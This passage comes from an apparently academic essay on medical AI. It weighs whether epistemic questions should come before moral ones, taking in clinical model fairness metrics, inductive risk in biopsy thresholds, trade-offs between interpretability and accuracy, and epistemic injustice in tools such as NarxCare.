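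Hatherley makes a strong case against a general duty to announce the use of software, since a patient learns very little about what to believe or choose from hearing that a model was used. But his answer on hidden priorities holds only if the doctor knows what the priorities are and discusses the options responsibly, which is close to the kind of norm Grote is looking for. For the insulin system, the doctor would have to know that the doses aim at tight control and raise the risk of low blood sugar with a patient who might care about it, though she could do this without mentioning the software. The comparison with lectures is also less convincing when the model's estimate is so much better than the doctor's own that she mostly follows it, because the model's priorities then influence her more than any half-remembered lecture.

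Some objections to medical models don't depend on missing information. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a patient's right to refuse AI involvement over rational concerns about the future of society, such as a few companies monopolising diagnosis. Hatherley finds this right implausibly broad, since patients have rational concerns about many healthcare practices that they cannot opt out of. He also doubts that hospitals could afford to run parallel systems without machine learning. Whoever is right, a patient who refuses on these grounds may fully understand the model's output, so a better account of what to infer from it wouldn't answer her objection.

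### Fair models and fair decisions

Models often work better for some groups of patients than for others. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* attributes these gaps to biological differences and to biases in society, data and algorithms, and warns that developers often fail to test models rigorously across diverse populations. Grote and Berens gave the example of a model trained mainly on middle-aged Westerners, which may be less accurate for people of East Asian ancestry. They proposed validating models separately for different groups, and perhaps requiring a second opinion for patients for whom the model works poorly.

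In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) argue that a fair model need not be equally accurate for everyone. They defend what they call affirmative algorithms, which learn from diverse data and perform better for traditionally disadvantaged groups. Such a model would be unfair by standard measures. Grote and Keeling reply that fairness should be judged by the final decision, which a clinician makes with the model's help, rather than by the model's output.

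In an invented example, dermatologists working alone catch 85 percent of cases of a disease on light skin and 65 percent on dark skin. A model that was especially good with dark skin might help them reach 88 percent for both. Making the model equally good for both groups could bring back the gap.

This shifts the question from the model to how clinicians use it. If the dermatologists distrusted the model more when the patient had dark skin, the benefit would disappear, and testing the model alone would not reveal this. A suitable norm would be to measure the accuracy of the final decisions for each group and tell clinicians how far they should rely on the model in each. Hospitals may struggle to follow this norm when a group is small, a difficulty that arose with women of mixed ethnicity in the NHS mammography study.

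Better evidence would not settle what "equally good" means, however. Cava Lab's *Fair Machine Learning for Health Care* points out that different measures of fairness can conflict. One of them, equalized odds, requires the same sensitivity and the same specificity in every group. Another requires equal predictive value, so that a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the patient belongs to. The conflict follows from a short formula:

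odds that a flag is right = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the invented model has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity in each of two groups of patients, so that the first factor is 9 in both. In group A, 10 percent of people have the disease, so the odds that a flag is right are 9 × 1/9, or 1 to 1, and 50 percent of flags are right. In group B, 20 percent have it, so the odds are 9 × 1/4, or 2.25 to 1, and 69 percent of flags are right. As long as a model finds some cases and makes some false alarms, equal error rates must produce unequal predictive values whenever the disease is more common in one group.

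A hospital could raise the threshold for group A to make its flags more trustworthy. Suppose this lowered sensitivity in that group to 80 percent and raised specificity to 96 percent. A flag would then be right 69 percent of the time in both groups. But the model would now miss 20 of every 100 ill people in group A and only 10 of every 100 in group B. Healthy people in group A would have fewer false alarms than those in group B, 4 per 100 instead of 10.

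Epistemology can help a good deal here. For instance, it matters whether group B really has more disease or whether doctors have been missing cases in group A, which would make the prevalence figures wrong. A doctor who knows the correct figures can also interpret a flag properly in either group, so a difference in predictive value need not mislead her. This removes one complaint against equal error rates. But a hospital that knew every number in the example would still have to choose a threshold, and that choice determines who has a missed disease and who has an unnecessary biopsy. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes fairness as something people judge by legal or ethical principles, which vary with the local government and culture. On that description, the choice of fairness measure is not fundamentally an epistemic matter.

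The philosopher Fabian Beigang has proposed reconciling the two measures with methods from causal inference. Roughly, the idea is to isolate the influence of group membership by comparing members of the two groups who are alike in other relevant respects. Suppose group B has more disease only because its members are older. Then the disease would be equally common among 60-year-olds in both groups, and by the formula, equal error rates would produce equal predictive values.

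If this works, part of what looked like a clash of values comes from a crude comparison, which is the sort of result Grote's method should produce. But someone still has to choose how the patients being compared should be alike. Matching them by age seems harmless. If group B has more disease because its members live in damp, overcrowded housing, matching patients by housing would also make the two measures agree. The hospital could adjust for bad housing as a background difference, like age, or treat it as part of the unfairness it ought to be measuring, and which it should do is a question about justice.

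## Whether moral values already shape the epistemic questions

In the fairness example, the hospital established the facts about each group before making the moral choice of a threshold. This order suits Grote's method. Many philosophers of science would say that moral values had come in much earlier, because they help determine how much evidence is enough and which methods are good. If so, nobody can fully isolate the epistemic core of a problem, because part of it is moral.

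### The cost of being wrong

These philosophers reject the value-free ideal of science. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor explain in *Responsible AI for Research* that, under this ideal, moral and social values may influence which questions scientists ask and what people do with the answers. But only epistemic values such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity should count when scientists work out those answers.

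The best-known objection is the argument from inductive risk, which Richard Rudner made in 1953 and Heather Douglas later developed. Evidence rarely makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For instance, someone who declares a substance safe to eat has to consider what will happen if it isn't.

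A calculation with invented costs applies this to the radiologist whose screen shows a 30 percent probability of cancer. Let *p* be that probability, *M* the harm of missing a cancer and *B* the harm of a needless biopsy. Without a biopsy, the expected harm is *p* × *M*. With one, it is (1 − *p*) × *B*. The biopsy is the better choice when the first figure is larger than the second, which is the case when:

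*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is justified once the probability of cancer exceeds 10 percent, so a woman with a 30 percent probability should have one. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and she should not have the biopsy, even though the image, the model and the evidence are the same.

Commercial cut-offs can imply a value judgement that no one has stated. Lunit advises counting any score above 10 percent from its mammography product as suspicious. If those scores were well-calibrated probabilities, following this advice would mean treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

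The classic reply to Rudner is that scientists can report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and leave the threshold to whoever has to act. This reply suits decision support well, because the model outputs a number, and a doctor and her patient can then decide how much each kind of mistake matters to them.

But a probability estimate can also be wrong. As Mussgnug and colleagues point out, somebody has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough, and then Rudner's argument applies again. Suppose a model gives a group of women a score of 30 percent, but only 20 percent of them have cancer. A woman whose threshold for a biopsy is 10 percent would have one either way, so the error makes no difference to her. A woman whose threshold is 25 percent would have a biopsy that she would have declined had she known the true figure. How much miscalibration a developer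 can tolerate therefore depends on what people will do with the scores and how much harm their mistakes will cause.

This answer is correct, but how much it matters depends on how much data there is. With data on many thousands of cancers, two developers who disagreed completely about how bad each kind of error would be would probably still accept the same estimate of how well the scores match reality. They might not agree on the estimate for women of mixed ethnicity in the NHS study, who had only 21 cancers. One developer could reasonably refuse to offer the model to these women until there was more evidence, while the other could reasonably worry about denying them a better test in the meantime. Grote's method is therefore easier to defend where there is plenty of evidence than for the small groups whose treatment raises some of the hardest questions of fairness.

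Philosophers have since extended Rudner's argument from the acceptance of hypotheses to almost every choice of method. Grote and Buchholz consider Justin Biddle's 2022 paper on software that predicts reoffending the most representative application of the argument to machine learning. Biddle finds value judgements in how developers define the problem, select the data, present the output, fit the model into an institution, balance accuracy against interpretability and choose a measure of fairness. He argues that some of these trade-offs would remain whatever future research achieved, but does not commit to which ones. Koray Karaca (2021) makes a similar argument about models that detect cancer, where developers have to choose a performance measure that balances classifying sick people correctly against classifying healthy people correctly.

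The definition of the problem is perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. In the NHS study, the mammogram model looked far more sensitive when the researchers counted only the cancers that screening found than when they also counted those that surfaced later. Both results are accurate, but which better describes the model's performance depends on what screening is for. People who worry about treating harmless tumours may answer that differently from people who worry about late diagnosis.

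Helen Longino's objection is more fundamental, because she questions whether epistemic values are separate from other values at all. Scientists often have to choose between epistemic values, such as simplicity and fit with the data, or breadth and accuracy. Longino argues that they can't make this choice without non-epistemic judgements, which depend on their social and political setting. She concludes that scientific communities need diverse members and ways for critics to be heard. On her view, an ethicist can't start with the purely epistemic part of a problem, because no such part exists.

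### When a trade-off is real

Grote and Buchholz answer this argument in *Shaking up the dogma*, using the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They claim that epistemic grounds alone can settle at least some supposed conflicts of value. They do not defend the value-free ideal, and say they are "by no means" arguing that models are value-neutral.

They borrow Daniel Steel's distinction between epistemic values, which help people acquire true beliefs, and non-epistemic values, which promote moral or social goods. Accuracy is epistemic in its own right, while interpretability is epistemic more indirectly, because it helps people check a model's output, detect biases or compare its reasoning with their own.

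Grote and Buchholz then set two conditions for a genuine trade-off:

- **T1:** There are two conflicting aims that nobody can satisfy at the same time.
- **T2:** The choice between them is hard, because each option is better in some relevant respects and neither is as good as the other in all of them.

They give the example of a government that tests a policy with a randomised trial. Random assignment is the best way to learn whether the policy works, but it gives some people what looks like the worse option. If another design were equally informative and treated everyone fairly, there would be no trade-off between learning and fairness.

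One way to escape a trade-off is therefore to find a model that satisfies both aims, so that T1 fails. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin did this for COMPAS, a complex proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Her replacement, three rules that use only age and number of past crimes, is equally accurate. Grote and Buchholz also say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, whereas mathematicians have proved that the two fairness measures must.

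Rudin's approach works best on tables of meaningful variables, whereas a mammogram is a grid of pixels. For medical images, Grote and Buchholz rely on hybrids such as Barnett's network, which compares a lesion with typical cases. They admit that "interpretability" means something different here, since a deep network with built-in medical knowledge is not simple. They describe the network's accuracy as close to the state of the art. If it misses a few more cancers than the best opaque model, somebody has to decide whether its clearer reasoning justifies the additional missed cancers. An epistemic answer is possible if radiologists who use the hybrid catch more cancers overall, but Grote and Buchholz are cautious about whether there is enough evidence for that.

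The other escape is to show that one aim clearly matters more in the situation, so that T2 fails. Grote and Buchholz give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Its predictions are hypotheses that biologists then test by experiment, and the mechanisms of protein folding are still poorly understood. Researchers should therefore choose the most accurate model and leave understanding for later. They may eventually be able to distil what the opaque model has learned into a simpler one, though nobody had tried this with AlphaFold when Grote and Buchholz wrote.

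Predictions are harder to check in the clinic than in biology. A biopsy tests the prediction when the model flags a woman, but women it clears don't get one, so a missed cancer may not come to light for years. Doctors therefore have more reason than biologists to ask how the model reached its prediction. Grote and Buchholz agree that both aims matter in image-based diagnosis. They add that the model that wins a benchmark competition may not be the best one for a hospital.

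Their solutions also depend on people having clearly specified where and why they will use the model. This is reasonable, but values often shape the purpose. A screening programme meant to find every possible cancer needs a different model from one also meant to spare women unnecessary treatment. Once the purpose is fixed, which model serves it best may be an epistemic question. The second of the four steps in the general method Grote and Buchholz recommend is to identify the epistemic *and moral* values at stake, before anyone looks for a modelling solution. So their version of the priority thesis allows ethics to help set up the problem, as long as people then look for an epistemic solution before weighing moral values against each other.

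This thesis is modest, which makes it more plausible. Grote and Buchholz say that even when the search fails, it makes clearer when people have to resort to moral values. Tom Sterkenburg (2024) also usefully distinguishes the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data into a model, from the trained model itself. He argues that inductive risk does not show that the algorithm must be laden with moral values, even if the model is.

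### Values in the process that builds the model

Other philosophers want ethics and epistemology to proceed together from the start. In *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI*, Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans (2022) call their framework "epistemology-cum-ethics" to signal that the two are equally important. They propose asking whether to trust the whole process that leads to an output, from design to assessment, and not just the output itself. They also want non-experts to take part in the assessment. Designers would have to consider values explicitly at each stage, and everyone involved should be able to inspect those values.

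Part of their argument starts from the view of Durán and others that a system's reliability depends on how people design, test and use it. According to Mussgnug and colleagues, Russo and her co-authors complicate this view by arguing that most of the people who ought to have a say cannot check technical reliability themselves. These people can still ask whether the developers took care and whether the institutions involved have incentives to make the system reliable. For example, a hospital manager who can't evaluate a neural network can find out who paid for the validation study and whether the vendor loses money when the model fails.

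This argument is attractive because it gives moral facts a role in deciding what to believe, but it is less of a problem for Grote's position than it may seem. The manager asks about the vendor's incentives because they bear on whether the model works, so they are higher-order evidence, which Grote recommended in 2021. The argument does show that an ethicist looking for such evidence has to examine money and professional conduct as well as error rates. Babushkina classes the framework as applied ethics for designing and auditing systems. She herself holds the opposite view of the order, that moral norms for using AI depend on epistemic norms about its outputs.

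Grote and Buchholz mostly accept this account of the larger picture, as well as that of Emanuele Ratti and Russo (2024), who add that using a model can disrupt the moral norms of a field such as healthcare. Leaving the larger picture to others and working problem by problem is sensible up to a point. A radiologist reading a mammogram can't redesign the software, and needs to know what to believe about this patient. But she relies on choices that other people made about the data, the threshold and the purpose. The committee that buys the system can still question those choices, and would be unwise to treat them as settled facts.

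### The patient who refuses blood

Giorgia Pozzi and Juan Durán argue that a patient's values should affect even the assessment of a single recommendation. They oppose the informativeness account, which holds that ethical considerations do not influence epistemic evaluation. Their main target is a 2016 survey of the ethics of algorithms, in which Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues trace ethical concerns to inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided evidence.

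Pozzi and Durán imagine a reliable system that diagnoses a patient with melanoma, recommends chemotherapy and gives a good explanation. The physician can neither check the system nor overrule it. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which doctors may treat with a blood transfusion, but this patient's values rule out transfusions. Pozzi and Durán hold that the physician may still believe that chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, but not that it is best for this patient overall. The patient's values therefore change what the physician ought to believe. Pozzi and Durán want the system to take those values into account and produce a new recommendation, such as surgery, because otherwise it will keep recommending chemotherapy.

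A defender of Grote could reply that the patient's values don't change the medical facts, such as how likely the mole is to be cancerous or how likely chemotherapy is to shrink the tumour. Those values change the question from which treatment works best on the disease to which one this person should have. This reply works for diagnoses and risk estimates but is weaker for treatment recommendations, because "best treatment" already includes a view about which outcomes matter, as the dispute over Watson's ranking of cancer treatments showed. A doctor can't know how much to rely on such a recommendation until she knows whose priorities went into it.

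It also matters that the physician in the case cannot overrule the system. In decision support as Grote describes it, she could hear the patient's objection and look for another treatment herself. Pozzi and Durán anticipate this point and answer that she may not know of a suitable alternative, and that some systems already replace medical judgement in practice.

Whether Pozzi and Durán's criticism applies to Grote depends on how firmly he separates epistemology from ethics. They accept using epistemology in the service of ethics, but they object to treating it as autonomous, so that no ethical consideration can reopen an epistemic verdict. Their objection would apply to a method that permanently fixed the norms for relying on models before anyone asked patients what they cared about. But giving epistemology priority in Grote's sense doesn't require this. A doctor could work out what the evidence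 supports, learn that her patient refuses blood transfusions, and go back to the evidence with a better question.

### Whose word counts

Pozzi and Durán also think that the system wrongs the patient as a knower, which Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice. In Fricker's central cases, a listener gives someone's word too little weight out of prejudice. The listener may then treat the speaker as a mere source of information, when she should be an informant who can tell others what she knows. Being a source of information is fine during a blood test, but on Pozzi and Durán's account the melanoma patient has no other role. The system can process her test results but cannot take into account what she says about transfusions.

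Pozzi's main real-world example is NarxCare, software that American clinicians use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. The score can count against a patient who says she is in pain and takes her drugs as prescribed. Clinicians may also find the score hard to ignore, since using such systems is effectively mandatory.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, connect this problem with who controls a medical system. On the theory they adopt, people have meaningful control only if the system, together with the institution around it, responds to the relevant reasons of the people involved. At least one person must also understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. If nobody takes a patient's account of her pain seriously, her reasons cannot influence what happens,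 even if a human doctor is formally in charge. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio trace such exclusion to inequalities of power and warn that inviting patients to participate won't be enough, and may even subtly exploit them, if nobody acts on what they say.

This seriously challenges an approach that relies on better norms for belief. A doctor may correctly judge that a score is misleading and still refuse the prescription because she fears an investigation. Her beliefs are already sound, so the remedy has to be a change in the rules or in who makes them.

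In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) brings the argument back towards epistemology. He thinks that charges of epistemic injustice need evidence, because giving someone's word little weight is not always unjust. Airline passengers have a strong interest in a safe flight, but ignoring their views on how to fly the plane doesn't wrong them. Even if clinicians trust software too much, this is not an injustice in Fricker's sense unless prejudice is also involved, and researchers have rarely investigated how often prejudice is the cause.

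Hummel nevertheless concludes, based on NarxCare's accuracy, that it does involve epistemic injustice. Researchers who checked one of its risk measures against a World Health Organization questionnaire found that the patients the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. The score therefore displaced relevant knowledge that patients and clinicians had. If a future score predicted addiction much better than patients and doctors could, setting aside their judgement on that point might not be unjust. Even if it were, Hummel argues, the injustice would have to be weighed against other goods, such as better care.

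Grote could almost count this as a fifth case for his method, since it makes a moral charge depend largely on who is in a position to know. But Hummel also distinguishes solving a medical problem from deciding what the problem is. An opioid score may reduce prescriptions so effectively that fewer prescriptions become the goal, instead of less pain and less addiction, and an accuracy figure can't reveal that mistake. Patients' experience may be indispensable when choosing the goal, and that choice is partly moral from the beginning.

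Even the demand for evidence can be unfair to patients. Hummel gives the example of fibromyalgia, in which people have persistent complaints but established tests find nothing. If researchers accepted only test results as evidence, they would rule out these patients' testimony before asking whether anyone had wrongly ignored it. Similarly, if researchers check an opioid score against medical records written by doctors who disbelieved certain patients, the score may look accurate because it repeats the doctors' mistake.
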